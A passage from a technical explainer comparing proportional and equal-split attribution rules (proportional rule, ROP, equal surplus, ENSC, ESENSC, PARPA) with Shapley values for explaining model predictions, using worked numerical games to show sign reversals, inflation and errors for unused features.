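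Reversal can occur without mixed signs, because it depends on D and A having opposite signs. If two features raise the prediction by 1 and 2 alone but lower it by 3 together, the proportional rule gives (−1, −2) and the Shapley value gives (−2, −1). This game satisfies the condition of Zou and colleagues, since both stand-alone contributions are positive. The proportional result is defensible for two business partners dividing a joint loss, because the larger partner bears more of it. As an explanation of a prediction it is misleading, because it gives the more negative score to the feature whose contribution is higher whether it is added first or second. Such cases should be less common than reversal in games with mixed signs, where opposing contributions have already cancelled much of A.

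### Axioms that require the reversal

*Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2025) does cover mixed signs, because it assumes only that the stand-alone worths do not sum to zero. Most explanation games meet that condition, so the theorem applies to them. Anyone who rejects the reversed attributions in those games must reject at least one of its axioms.

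Two of their axioms are enough to produce the reversal in the two-feature game above. Under the strong inessential-game property, each player receives exactly a_i when D equals A. Under grand-coalition normalization, if D falls by A while every smaller coalition's value stays the same, each player's payoff falls by a_i. Since A is −1 in this game, lowering D by A raises it by 1.

| D | Proportional rule | Shapley value |
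|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3, 2 | −3, 2 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| 1 | 3, −2 | −2, 3 |
| 2 | 6, −4 | −1.5, 3.5 |

In the proportional column, the first row follows from the first axiom. Each later row follows from the one before it by subtracting −3 from feature 1's attribution and 2 from feature 2's. Both attributions pass through zero and change sign. This reasoning covers only whole multiples of A. Funaki and colleagues extend it to fractional multiples with a further axiom, that dividing D in stages must give the same result as dividing it at once. They then use continuity to extend it to every real value of D, including negative ones.

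A shorter proof in the same paper replaces most of this with grand-coalition homogeneity. This axiom requires that if D is multiplied by some number and nothing else changes, every payoff is multiplied by that number too. For positive numbers, this means that players' relative shares should not depend on the size of the total. But the axiom covers all real numbers, so multiplying D by −1 must reverse the sign of every payoff, and multiplying it by 0 must make every payoff 0.

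Funaki and colleagues defend normalization as a description of bargaining, in which each party first secures what it could earn alone and then negotiates over the rest. That seems reasonable for people, but a feature has no such guaranteed amount. If only v(N) changes, only the interaction among all the features changes. In the Shapley column, each feature receives half of every such change, regardless of its effect alone. They also prove that no linear rule can satisfy normalization on the class of all games, so the Shapley value, which is linear, cannot satisfy it. For explanations, this seems a better reason to give up normalization than to give up the Shapley value.

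The axiom about dividing in stages comes from bankruptcy problems, in which creditors share an estate too small to pay them all. An estate cannot be negative, but Funaki and colleagues note that the worth of a full group of players can be positive, negative or zero, and they deliberately apply the axiom in all three cases. The reversal thus results from applying principles for sharing a positive amount to totals of any sign.

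### Inflation when contributions cancel

A positive factor keeps the order of the contributions but can still distort their sizes. Suppose the baseline is zero, v(1) = 10, v(2) = −9 and v(12) = 15. The two contributions nearly cancel, so A is 1, while D is 15. The proportional rule therefore multiplies both contributions by 15 and gives (150, −135), even though no coalition value is more than 15 from the baseline. The Shapley value splits the interaction dividend of 14 equally and gives (17, −2).

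A small A does not cause this by itself. We can write the factor as

D / A = 1 + (D − A) / A,

and D − A is the sum of the interaction dividends. If that sum is zero, the factor is 1 however small A is. With contributions of 10 and −9 and no interaction, D is 1 and the attributions are simply 10 and −9. Inflation requires an interaction total that is large compared with A.

When features' standalone contributions have mixed signs, their sum A can be small compared with the individual contributions. Suppose two features contribute 100 and −99 alone and have an interaction dividend of 4. The interaction is only about 4% of the size of either contribution, but it raises the total to be allocated, D, from 1 to 5. The proportional rule multiplies each contribution by D/A = 5, giving (500, −495), whereas the Shapley values are (102, −97). If all the contributions had the same sign, A would be at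 least as large as any one of them in absolute size, so no attribution could exceed D in absolute size.

The results are also unstable when A is close to 0. In the next table, v(1) stays at 10, v(12) stays at 15, and only v(2) changes.

| v(2) | A | D / A | Proportional rule | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 1 | 15 | 150, −135 | 17, −2 |
| −9.9 | 0.1 | 150 | 1,500, −1,485 | 17.45, −2.45 |
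| −10 | 0 | undefined | none | 17.5, −2.5 |
| −10.1 | −0.1 | −150 | −1,500, 1,515 | 17.55, −2.55 |

Between the second row and the last, v(2) changes by 0.2. This moves feature 1's proportional attribution from 1,500 to −1,500, but changes its Shapley value by only 0.1. A different sample of background rows could easily change v(2) by 0.2. Even in the first row, where A is still 1, an error of 0.01 in v(2) changes feature 1's attribution by about 1.5.

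A few such predictions can also dominate a summary of the whole dataset. If a feature has an attribution of 2 in ninety-nine predictions and 1,500 in one, its average is about 17. This may be one reason the proportional-type rules that Hiraki and colleagues tested sometimes deviated widely from SHAP.

### When one of the totals is zero

The rule is undefined when A is zero. This can happen because the contributions cancel, as in the third row of the table above, or because no feature has any effect alone. For example, if f = x1x2, the observation is (1, 1) and the background row is all zeros, then both stand-alone contributions are zero and D is 1. The proportional rule gives 0 · 1 / 0, while the Shapley value gives each feature 0.5. The same can happen with a decision tree whose output changes only when two conditions both hold.

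The rule can fail even in additive models, where it is otherwise exact. If two features contribute 5 and −5 and do not interact, A and D are both zero. The right attributions are 5 and −5, but the formula gives 0 / 0, which is undefined.

In software, the undefined case may not cause an error. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so contributions of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 can sum to about 0.00000000000000006 instead of zero. A program that checks only whether A equals zero would then divide by this number. If D is 1, the first feature would receive an attribution of nearly two quadrillion.

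When D is zero and A is not, the proportional rule assigns zero to every feature. Hiraki and colleagues set aside the case D = 0 because they consider attribution trivial there, but attributions from other methods need not be. Suppose that in a model of house prices, in thousands, a good location alone adds 40 to the baseline, a poor condition alone subtracts 30, and the two together leave the price at the baseline. The Shapley values are 35 and −35, which show that two strong and opposite influences produced the average price. The proportional rule gives (0, 0), as if neither the location nor the condition had mattered.

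This also matters when a prediction is only near the baseline. If the two features together add 1 to the price, the factor is 0.1 and the rule gives (4, −3), compared with Shapley values of 35.5 and −34.5. The attributions shrink towards zero as the prediction approaches the baseline, even if the separate effects stay the same. Someone comparing two houses could conclude that location matters less for the one whose predicted price is closer to the baseline.

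### Using removal contributions instead

Another proportional rule starts from the complete set of features. It replaces each stand-alone contribution with the removal contribution m_i and divides by their sum, M:

m_i · D / M.

Hiraki and colleagues call this rule ROP, and they call its equal-weight average with the proportional rule PAROP. Zou (2021), in *Proportional Values for Cooperative Games*, studies ROP under another name and shows that it is the dual of the proportional rule. The dual of a game assigns to each set of features the change in the prediction when the whole set is withheld. A feature's stand-alone contribution in the dual is its removal contribution in the original game, and D is the same in both. ROP therefore has the same faults as the proportional rule, with M in place of A. The ranking by removal contributions reverses if D and M have opposite signs, the attributions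 can become very large if M is close to zero, and the rule is undefined if M is zero. Every feature still receives zero when D is zero and M is not.

Zou derives the rule from how each player's presence affects the others' payoffs. Each player should receive the same fraction of their total effect on everyone else. If D and M have opposite signs, this fraction is negative, so players who benefit the others have to pay and players who harm them receive a reward.

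The two rules often fail in different games. With two features, m_1 = D − a_2 and m_2 = D − a_1, so M = 2D − A. If A and D have opposite signs, M has the same sign as D, and the removal-based rule preserves the order of m_1 and m_2. It reverses that order when D / A lies between 0 and 0.5, where the original rule does not. Both situations occur in the logistic model, depending on the baseline probability. In each row of the table, feature 1 raises the log-odds by 3 and feature 2 lowers them by 2.5.

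| Baseline | Proportional rule | ROP | PAROP | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.881 | −0.012, 0.056 | 0.050, −0.006 | 0.019, 0.025 | 0.330, −0.286 |
| 0.119 | 0.077, −0.014 | −0.029, 0.092 | 0.024, 0.039 | 0.392, −0.328 |

The average can be wrong even when one of the two rules is correct. In both rows, PAROP gives feature 2 a positive attribution, although it lowers the probability at either baseline. This attribution is also larger than feature 1's. The average also keeps half of any inflation. In the game with contributions of 10 and −9, ROP gives about (12.4, 2.6), but PAROP gives (81.2, −66.2).

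With three or more features, both rules can reverse signs in the same game. Let the baseline be zero and the coalition values be v(1) = 2, v(2) = −1, v(3) = −2, v(12) = 3, v(13) = 2, v(23) = −1 and v(123) = 1. Each feature's removal contribution equals its stand-alone contribution, so A and M are both −1, while D is 1. The proportional rule, ROP and PAROP all give (−2, 1, 2). Feature 1 raises the prediction by 2 whether it is the first or the last feature known, but all three rules attribute a decrease of 2 to it. The Shapley values are about (2.67, −0.33, −1.33).

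### The proportional Shapley value

The rules so far apply one factor to the whole game, so interactions among some features change the attributions of all the others. Suppose three features contribute 10, −9 and 20, and the only interaction is a dividend of 14 between the first two. The third feature adds exactly 20 to every coalition, but the proportional rule gives it 33.3 because it multiplies every contribution by D / A, which is 35 / 21. Game theorists call such a player a dummy and usually require that it receive its stand-alone worth. Zou and colleagues prove that with three or more players, no rule in a family built on proportional division can always satisfy this requirement.

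Béal and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing each interaction separately. Their proportional Shapley value shares the dividend λ_T of a set T among its members in proportion to their stand-alone contributions instead of equally:

φ_i = Σ λ_T · a_i / a(T), summed over all sets T that contain i,

where a(T) is the sum of the stand-alone contributions in T. Béal and colleagues illustrate their value with farmers who pool land of different sizes. It gives each farmer a part of the joint harvest in proportion to the land contributed, which is a natural result when every plot has a positive size.

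With mixed signs, however, each interacting set now brings its own denominator, which can be negative or close to zero. In the three-feature game the only interaction is the dividend of 4 between features 1 and 3, whose contributions are 4 and −5. Their sum is −1. Feature 1 therefore receives 4 · 4 / (−1) = −16 from the interaction, and feature 3 receives 4 · (−5) / (−1) = 20. Adding their own contributions gives

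(−12, −1, 15),

compared with (−4, 1, 5) under the ordinary proportional rule and Shapley values of (6, −1, −3). Feature 2, which does not interact, now correctly receives −1. But the errors for the other two features are larger than before.

The proportional Shapley value can also go wrong when A and D are both positive and D / A is moderate, because the contributions of a pair of features can sum to nearly zero. In the game with contributions of 10, −9 and 20, both totals are positive and D / A is only 1.67, but the first two contributions sum to 1. The proportional Shapley value therefore divides their dividend of 14 into 140 and −126, which gives attributions of (150, −135, 20). The Shapley values are (17, −2, 20).

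Béal and colleagues prove that, for a given game in their domain, the proportional Shapley value equals a weighted Shapley value whose weights are the absolute stand-alone worths. A weighted Shapley value divides each dividend in proportion to positive weights, so each member's fraction lies between 0 and 1. The two values are equal because a common sign cancels in a_i / a(T), which no longer happens when the signs mix. In the three-feature game, absolute weights of 4 and 5 would give about (5.8, −1, −2.8), which is close to the ordinary Shapley value and far from the proportional rule's (−12, −1, 15). Neither version saves much computation, since both need the dividends, which in general require all 2^n coalition values.

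## How equal-split rules mislead, and how one of them was corrected

Equal-split rules add the same amount to every feature, whereas proportional rules multiply every contribution by the same factor. Equal-split rules divide only by the number of features, so they avoid the huge attributions and reversed rankings described in the previous section. Their errors come from giving some of the added amount to features that had no part in producing it.

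### Equal division and equal surplus

Equal division, the simplest of these rules, gives each feature D / n and needs only the baseline and the prediction. In the three-feature game, every feature receives 0.67, even though feature 3 on its own lowers the prediction by 5. Because every attribution has the same sign as D, equal division cannot show that features moved the prediction in opposite directions.

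Zou, van den Brink and Funaki (2020), in *Sharing the Surplus and Proportional Values*, compare rules by how they treat two amounts: the sum of the stand-alone contributions, A, and the remainder, D − A. Equal division splits both equally, and the proportional rule splits both in proportion to the stand-alone contributions. The equal-surplus rule lets each feature keep its own contribution and splits only the remainder equally:

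a_i + (D − A) / n.

Subtracting one feature's attribution from another's cancels the equal share and leaves a_i − a_j, so the rule always keeps the order of the stand-alone contributions. It also works when A is zero.

With two features, the equal-surplus rule gives the Shapley values, because the only possible interaction is between those two features and the Shapley value also splits it equally. The rule therefore gives the correct attributions in all the two-feature games where the proportional rule failed.

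The rule can mislead once there are three or more features. D − A is the sum of the interaction dividends, and the rule gives every feature 1/n of it, even features that take no part in any interaction. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) describes the rule as reasonable when individual and joint benefits are neatly separable. Those benefits usually can't be separated this way in a model, because a joint effect belongs to particular features.

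In the three-feature game, D − A is 4, all of which comes from the interaction between features 1 and 3. Each feature receives a third of this on top of its own contribution, which gives (5.33, 0.33, −3.67). Feature 2 gets a positive attribution even though it always lowers the prediction. If we add a column that the model does not use, the equal share falls to 1 and the attributions become (5, 0, −4, 1), so the unused column appears to have raised the prediction.

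The same thing can happen in the lending example with the long repayment history and the recent missed payment. Suppose the data also include the applicant's postcode, which the model ignores. The equal-surplus rule gives −0.257 to the repayment history, +0.359 to the missed payment and −0.145 to the postcode. The applicant would read that their postcode had lowered the risk by 14.5 percentage points, although the prediction is only 4.3 points below the baseline.

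Unused columns also change the attributions of the features that matter. Adding nine of them to the three-feature game makes the equal share 4/12, so the unused columns together receive 3 of the 4 units that features 1 and 3 produced. Feature 2 now receives −0.67, which has the right sign only because the unused columns were added.

Even the order that the rule preserves may be a poor guide, since it depends only on what each feature does alone. In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) ranked the features in a dataset on compressive strength by several methods, then removed them in order and retrained the model. The equal-surplus ranking was among the worst at finding the features whose removal harmed the model most. They suggest that valuing features individually misses important relationships between them. Their game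 divides a model's accuracy rather than a single prediction, so the result applies only loosely to attributions for single predictions.

### Starting from the other end

The mirror image of the equal-surplus rule starts from the removal contributions:

m_i + (D − M) / n.

Economists call it the egalitarian nonseparable contribution, or ENSC. Driessen and Funaki's *Reduced Game Properties of Egalitarian Division Rules for TU-Games* treats both rules as versions of one scheme, in which each player first receives some individual contribution and all players then share the surplus equally.

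In the three-feature game, the removal contributions of 8, −1 and −1 sum to 6, which is 4 more than D. ENSC therefore subtracts 4/3 from each. This keeps their order, so features 2 and 3 tie, even though feature 3 alone lowers the prediction by 5.

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Unused column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal surplus | 5.33 | 0.33 | −3.67 | |
| Equal surplus, with an unused column | 5 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
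| ENSC | 6.67 | −2.33 | −2.33 | |
| ENSC, with an unused column | 7 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Average of the two, with an unused column | 6 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The two rules make opposite errors on the unused column, attributing +1 and −1 to it, so their average gives it zero. The average also gives the other three features their Shapley values, whether or not the unused column is included. In the lending example, ENSC gives the postcode +0.145, and averaging the two rules again removes the error.

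### Why the average is exact for pairwise interactions

Dividends show why the errors cancel. A feature's stand-alone contribution contains only its own dividend, because no interaction has yet taken effect. Its removal contribution contains its own dividend plus the whole dividend of every interaction it belongs to, because withholding the feature destroys them all. The average of the two,

b_i = (a_i + m_i) / 2,

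therefore consists of the feature's own dividend and half of each of its interactions. If all interactions are between pairs, half is exactly the Shapley share. The b_i then sum to D, and nothing remains to split equally.

A formula of Guillermo Owen's from 1972, which Liu and colleagues use for sampling, gives another way to see this. Let g_i(q) be the expected marginal contribution of feature i when each other feature is known with probability q, independently of the rest. Owen proved that the Shapley value is the area under this curve:

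φ_i = ∫ g_i(q) dq, from q = 0 to q = 1.

The curve's height is a_i at q = 0, where no other feature is known, and m_i at q = 1, where all the others are known. b_i estimates the area under the curve by averaging these two heights. The curve is the sum of λ_T · q^(|T| − 1) over the sets T that contain i, where λ_T is the dividend of T. A pair contributes a straight line, so averaging its end points gives the exact area. An interaction of three features contributes a multiple of q². The area under q² is 1/3, but the average of its end points is 1/2.

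With three-way interactions, then, the b_i account for too much of the total, and the average of the two rules subtracts the excess equally from every feature. For example, suppose f = x1x2x3, the data has a fourth column that the model does not use, the observation is all ones and the background row is all zeros, so D is 1. The equal-surplus rule gives all four columns 0.25, and ENSC gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Their average is (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, −0.125), so the unused column appears to have lowered the prediction.

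The table generalises this to show how much a feature receives from an interaction it does not belong to. For a set T with dividend λ_T, it lists each amount as a multiple of λ_T / n.

| Rule | One feature in T | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal surplus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ENSC | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Average of equal surplus and ENSC | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
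| Shapley value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, proves that every efficient, symmetric and linear rule corresponds to one row of numbers of this kind, with an entry for each set size from 1 to n − 1. Only the Shapley value's row is all zeros. Under any other rule, a null feature receives part of an interaction whose size has a non-zero entry. Averaging removes the error for pairs but leaves one for larger sets that grows with their size.

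An interaction among all the features causes no such error, because it leaves no feature out. In a game with three features, the average therefore always equals the Shapley value, even with a three-way interaction. Dragan, Driessen and Funaki (1996), in *Collinearity between the Shapley value and the egalitarian division rules*, studied a class of games in which the Shapley value and these rules all lie on one straight line.

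Other methods share this rule's exactness for pairs. Some SHAP software samples an order of the features together with its reverse. If all interactions are between pairs, a feature's marginal contribution in the first order includes its pair dividends with the features before it, and its contribution in the reversed order includes those with the features after it. The average over the two orders is again b_i. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that Permutation SHAP and Kernel SHAP with paired sampling are both exact when all interactions are between pairs. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that paired Kernel SHAP is equivalent to fitting a model with second-order interactions.

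Averaging over one order and its reverse takes only 2n coalition values, two fewer than the average rule, and always gives null features zero. But when three or more features interact, the result can depend on which order is drawn. For f = x1x2x3, the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give (0.5, 0, 0.5), even though the three features have identical roles.

### The corrected rule, ESENSC

Hiraki and colleagues' rule, ESENSC (ESENSC_rev2 in the March version of the paper), keeps the average but assigns nothing to unused features. It has four steps.

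1. Compute the boundary score b_i = (a_i + m_i) / 2 for each feature.
2. Call a feature active if its stand-alone contribution or its removal contribution is not zero. Give every other feature zero.
3. Compute the residual, R = D − Σ b_i.
4. Give each active feature b_i + R / k, where k is the number of active features.

In the game for f = x1x2x3, the first three features each have a boundary score of 0.5 and the unused column has a score of zero. The scores sum to 1.5, so R is −0.5. Only the three active features share R, so each ends up with 0.5 − 0.167 = 0.333, its Shapley value, and the unused column stays at zero.

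Both contributions of a null feature are zero, so it cannot be active. When all interactions are between pairs, R is zero and ESENSC gives the Shapley values exactly. The rule needs 2n + 2 coalition values and has no settings to tune. In experiments, its attributions came close to exact SHAP.

Hiraki and colleagues also considered correcting the two rules separately before averaging them, so that only features with a non-zero a_i share the equal-surplus remainder and only those with a non-zero m_i share the ENSC remainder. They prefer ESENSC because it is defined for more games, and expect little practical difference between the two. Another reason to prefer ESENSC is that the separate correction no longer always gives the exact Shapley values for pairs of features. For f = x1 + 5x1x2 from the previous section, feature 2 has no effect alone, so feature 1 receives the whole equal-surplus remainder.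 The corrected equal-surplus rule gives (6, 0) and the corrected ENSC rule gives (3.5, 2.5), which average to (4.75, 1.25). ESENSC gives the Shapley values, (3.5, 2.5).

### The five axioms

Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies all five of a set of properties, including efficiency and the null-player property. In the March version, the other three are as follows.

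Restricted differential marginality compares two active features across two games with the same set of active features. If swapping one feature for the other changes each coalition's value by the same amount in both games, the difference between their attributions must also be the same in both. The intermediate inessential-game property requires each feature to receive its boundary score if the boundary scores sum to D. Reduction in computational complexity requires the attributions to depend only on the values of coalitions with 0, 1, n − 1 or n features.

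The proof starts with an inactive feature in a game with at least four features. Changing the values of the middle-sized coalitions, which the rule must ignore, can make this feature null. The null-player property then requires its attribution to be zero in the altered game, and the computational axiom requires the same attribution in the original game. For the active features, the proof subtracts R from the value of every coalition with n − 1 or n features. This leaves all the boundary scores unchanged but makes them sum to the new D, so each feature's attribution equals its score. Adding R back must then change every active feature's attribution by the same amount, which efficiency fixes at R / k.

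A later version of the paper replaces the last two axioms with pairwise interaction splitting and information parsimony. With four or more features, the Shapley value satisfies every axiom in this version except information parsimony, so the argument for preferring ESENSC is entirely about computation. The original fourth axiom was less neutral, because the Shapley value can violate it when large interactions cancel in R.

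Hiraki and colleagues show that none of the later axioms is redundant by dropping each in turn and giving a different rule that satisfies the rest. The bare boundary scores satisfy all of them except efficiency, and the uncorrected average satisfies all except the null-player property. Without restricted differential marginality, even a rule that divides R in proportion to the features' column numbers would satisfy the rest.

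The theorem says something only when there are at least four features. With one or two, the boundary scores always equal the Shapley values. With three, the permitted coalitions include all eight, so the limit excludes nothing. The Shapley value then satisfies all five axioms too, and it can differ from ESENSC. Let

f = x1 + x2 + x1x3 − x1x2x3,

with an observation of all ones and a background row of zeros. Feature 3 adds 1 if only feature 1 is known, and nothing in any other case. It is not null, but both its stand-alone and its removal contributions are zero. The Shapley values are (1.17, 0.67, 0.17), while ESENSC gives (1.25, 0.75, 0).

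### The distance from SHAP

For games in which every feature is active, Hiraki and colleagues bound the difference between ESENSC and SHAP using only the dividends of larger sets. The difference for feature i can be written as

Δ_i = Σ (s/2 − 1) · [ I(i, s) − J(s) ], summed over set sizes s from 3 to n − 1.

Here I(i, s) is the amount that the Shapley value gives feature i from all interactions among s features, and J(s) is the sum of those interactions' dividends, divided by n. The absolute difference cannot exceed the sum of the terms' absolute values. The factor s/2 − 1 is zero for pairs and grows with s, so an interaction among many features can cause more error than one among few features with the same dividend. The error is zero if I and J are equal at every size, which can happen even when interactions among many features are strong.

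In a game with four active features, a three-way dividend of 1.2 raises each of its three members' attributions by 0.05 and lowers the fourth feature's by 0.15.

This bound is impractical to compute, because finding the dividends generally takes as much computation as exact SHAP, but it helps identify which models suit the rule. ESENSC is exact for a boosted-tree model whose trees have at most two splits on any path, because such a model contains no interactions beyond pairs. This holds as long as we explain the summed output of the trees and fill in absent features from the background data. It is no longer guaranteed if we explain the probability instead.

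The residual R equals the sum of (1 − |T|/2) · λ_T over all interacting sets T, so a non-zero R proves that some interaction involves at least three features. This check needs no extra computation, but a zero R does not rule out such interactions, because positive and negative dividends can cancel.

### False zeros and sudden jumps

Any feature that has no effect when added first or last receives zero, even if it matters in between. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the limited computation rather than to a judgement about what such a feature deserves. The proof above supports them. With four or more features, a rule that uses only the boundary coalitions cannot distinguish an inactive feature from a null one, so it must give both zero or violate the null-player property.

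The resulting error can be large. Suppose a triage model adds 9 points to a patient's score if at least two of three warning signs are present, and 1 point if the patient is over 65. The patient is over 65 and has all three signs, and in the background row all four features are absent. Adding one sign to the background row doesn't change the score, and neither does removing one from the patient, because two remain. The three signs therefore count as inactive, and age is the only active feature.

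| Model | Method | Each warning sign | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Shapley value | 3 | 1 |
| As described | ESENSC | 0 | 10 |
| Each sign also adds 0.01 by itself | Shapley value | 3.01 | 1 |
| Each sign also adds 0.01 by itself | ESENSC | 2.26 | 3.25 |

In the first case, age receives all 10 points, although it added only 1. Redundant evidence causes this error, because the more warning signs a patient has beyond the required two, the less removing any one of them matters.

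If we leave age out and require any two of four signs, no feature is active. ESENSC is then undefined, since it would have to divide R among zero features. No other rule using the same information could satisfy both the null-player property, which would require all four attributions to be zero, and efficiency, which requires them to sum to 9. Hiraki and colleagues exclude such games from their theorem and argue that these games almost never arise from real data. Averaging over many background rows does make exact zeros less likely, since some rows will probably already contain one of the signs.

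The last two rows of the table show that ESENSC is also discontinuous, a separate fault that Hiraki and colleagues note. An extra 0.01 for each sign makes all four features active, so they share the residual of 9 equally. Age falls from 10 to 3.25, and each sign rises from 0 to 2.26. The Shapley values change by at most 0.01.

The correction has limited effect because a trained neural network usually gives even an irrelevant column some tiny weight. The column then counts as active and receives a full share of R, just as it would under the uncorrected average. In the game for f = x1x2x3, an effect of 0.001 from the fourth column changes its attribution from zero to about −0.124. Treating very small contributions as zero would avoid this, but it would add a threshold to a rule whose advantage is having nothing to tune. The attribution would also still jump, at the threshold instead of at zero.

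### A negative score for a helpful feature

ESENSC can get a sign wrong even in a game where nothing lowers the prediction. Hiraki and colleagues give a four-player game that is monotone, meaning that adding a player never reduces a coalition's value, in which one player nevertheless receives −0.05. A model with the same result is

f = 1.2x1x2x3 + 0.1x4,

again with an observation of all ones and a background row of zeros. Feature 4 adds 0.1 to every coalition and interacts with nothing.

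| Feature | a_i | m_i | b_i | ESENSC | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, each | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.1 |

The boundary scores sum to 1.9, but D is only 1.3. The excess of 0.6 comes entirely from the first three features, each of which received half of their joint dividend instead of a third. The rule subtracts this excess equally from all four active features, so feature 4 loses 0.15, which is more than its own effect, and its score becomes negative. If the data also had an unused column, that column would receive zero and rank above feature 4.

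This error cannot occur with the Shapley value, which averages marginal contributions, because the average cannot be negative when none of the contributions are. ESENSC does preserve order among active features, so a feature with both a larger stand-alone and a larger removal contribution than another receives a larger attribution. But the residual can still give an attribution the wrong sign.

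## Repairing proportional allocation

The proportional rule multiplies every stand-alone contribution by D / A, and this ratio causes its worst failures. Some of the repairs below replace the ratio only when it is negative, and others replace it for every game. None of them needs more coalition values than ESENSC does.

### Switching weights when the totals disagree

Hiraki and colleagues keep the proportional rule, which they abbreviate to PA, as long as D and A have the same sign. Otherwise they switch to a rule called RPA, and they call the combination PARPA. RPA also divides D in proportion to a set of weights, but feature i's weight is whatever remains of D after subtracting the stand-alone contributions of all the other features:

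w_i = D − (A − a_i) = D − A + a_i.

The weights sum to W = nD − (n − 1)A, and feature i receives w_i · D / W.

In the three-feature game, D − A is 4 and the stand-alone contributions are 4, −1 and −5, so the weights are 8, 3 and −1. They sum to 10, which makes D / W equal to 0.2, and the attributions are

(1.6, 0.6, −0.2).

These sum to 2 and rank the features in the order of their stand-alone contributions. The proportional rule gave (−4, 1, 5).

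Every weight is a stand-alone contribution plus the same amount, D − A, so the weights have the same order as the contributions. Multiplying them by D / W keeps that order if D / W is positive. When D and A have opposite signs, both terms of W have the sign of D, so D / W must be positive. When D and A have the same sign, the two terms of W work against each other. Hiraki and colleagues give a table of sign combinations in which RPA has a question mark for this case. The formula for W shows where the change happens:

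| Totals | Proportional rule | RPA |
|---|---|---|
| D / A above (n − 1)/n | keeps the order | keeps the order |
| D / A between 0 and (n − 1)/n | keeps the order | reverses it |
| D / A negative | reverses it | keeps the order |
| A zero, D not zero | undefined | keeps the order |

With three features the boundary is at 2/3, and with twenty it is at 0.95. RPA would be a poor rule on its own, because with many features it reverses the ranking as soon as D is slightly less than A. PARPA uses RPA only in the last two rows. In those rows, W is at least n times as large as D in absolute value, so PARPA is defined for every game in which D is not zero.

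### What PARPA leaves wrong

PARPA ranks the three features correctly by the effect each has alone, but feature 2 now has the wrong sign. PARPA gives it +0.6, although it lowers the prediction by 1 whatever else is known.

This happens because RPA's weight w_i is the feature's own effect plus the dividends of all interactions, including those between other features, whereas a removal contribution includes only the interactions the feature belongs to. In a game with two features, RPA is the same as ROP, the proportional rule based on removal contributions. With three or more, even a feature that interacts with nothing has the full interaction total added to its weight, which is why feature 2's weight goes from −1 to 3.

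A null feature has a weight of D − A for the same reason. If we add an unused column to the example, its weight is 4 and the attributions become

(1.14, 0.43, −0.14, 0.57).

The unused column appears to have raised the prediction half as much as feature 1 did. Nine unused columns would together receive 1.57 of the total of 2.

RPA also makes the features look more alike than they are. The difference between two attributions is (a_i − a_j) · D / W, and D / W is less than 1/n whenever D and A have opposite signs. Features 1 and 3 differ by 9 both when each acts alone and in their Shapley values, but their PARPA attributions differ by only 1.8. With twenty features, every difference would shrink to less than a twentieth of its original size.

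PARPA removes the inflation near A = 0 on one side only. The next table uses the earlier game in which v(1) is 10, v(12) is 15 and v(2) varies.

| v(2) | A | PARPA | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 1 | 150, −135 | 17, −2 |
| −9.9 | 0.1 | 1,500, −1,485 | 17.45, −2.45 |
| −10 | 0 | 12.5, 2.5 | 17.5, −2.5 |
| −10.1 | −0.1 | 12.51, 2.49 | 17.55, −2.55 |

When A is positive, PARPA is the proportional rule and inflates attributions by the same amount. When A reaches zero, the rule switches, and feature 1's attribution falls from 1,500 to 12.5. Hiraki and colleagues use the game in the first row to explain why PARPA still deviates widely from SHAP in their experiments.

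PARPA's attributions also still shrink to zero as the prediction approaches the baseline, because both of its branches multiply by D. If the predicted price in the house-price example is 1 below the baseline, D and A have opposite signs and PARPA gives about (2.4, −3.4), whereas the Shapley values are (34.5, −35.5).

The March version of the paper claimed that PARPA also preserves the order of the removal contributions. A small model shows that it cannot:

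f = 2x1 + x2 + x3 + 4x2x3,

with an observation of all ones and a background row of zeros. The stand-alone contributions are (2, 1, 1) and the removal contributions are (2, 5, 5). PARPA gives (4, 2, 2), so feature 1 comes first even though withholding it changes the prediction least. The Shapley values are (2, 3, 3). No rule could follow both orders in this game, since they contradict each other. The current version claims only that PARPA preserves the order of the stand-alone contributions.

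### When the order cannot be kept

Even preserving the order of the stand-alone contributions conflicts with efficiency and the null-player property in some games. Suppose feature 1 alone lowers the output by 1, feature 2 alone lowers it by 2, and the two together raise it by 3. A third feature is null. If the attributions follow the stand-alone order, the null feature must rank first, because 0 is greater than −1 and −2. The null-player property sets its attribution to zero, so neither of the others can be above zero. The three attributions then cannot sum to the 3 that efficiency requires.

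Any rule therefore has to give up something in this game.

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Null feature | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 1 | 2 | 0 | the order of features 1 and 2 |
| PARPA | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | zero for the null feature |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 0 | the null feature's place in the order |

The Shapley value does not satisfy the least important of these. Features 1 and 2 together raised the prediction, so both can reasonably rank above a feature that had no effect. PARPA instead gives the unused feature the largest of the three scores.

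Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that the three requirements are incompatible in general, and they exclude features with a stand-alone contribution of zero from the order comparison. But the conflict arises only if no feature alone moves the prediction in the direction of D. If one does, its attribution can be large enough to make the total correct. Every sign-mixed game with a nonzero D has such a feature, because it has contributions of both signs. In the three-feature game with an unused column, the Shapley values (6, −1, −3, 0) satisfy all three requirements. The impossibility result therefore does not justify the 0.57 that PARPA gives the unused column in that game.

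An easy improvement would be to apply RPA only to features with nonzero stand-alone contributions and give the rest zero. The example then returns to (1.6, 0.6, −0.2), with zero for the unused column, but feature 2 still has the wrong sign.

### Mixing stand-alone and removal contributions

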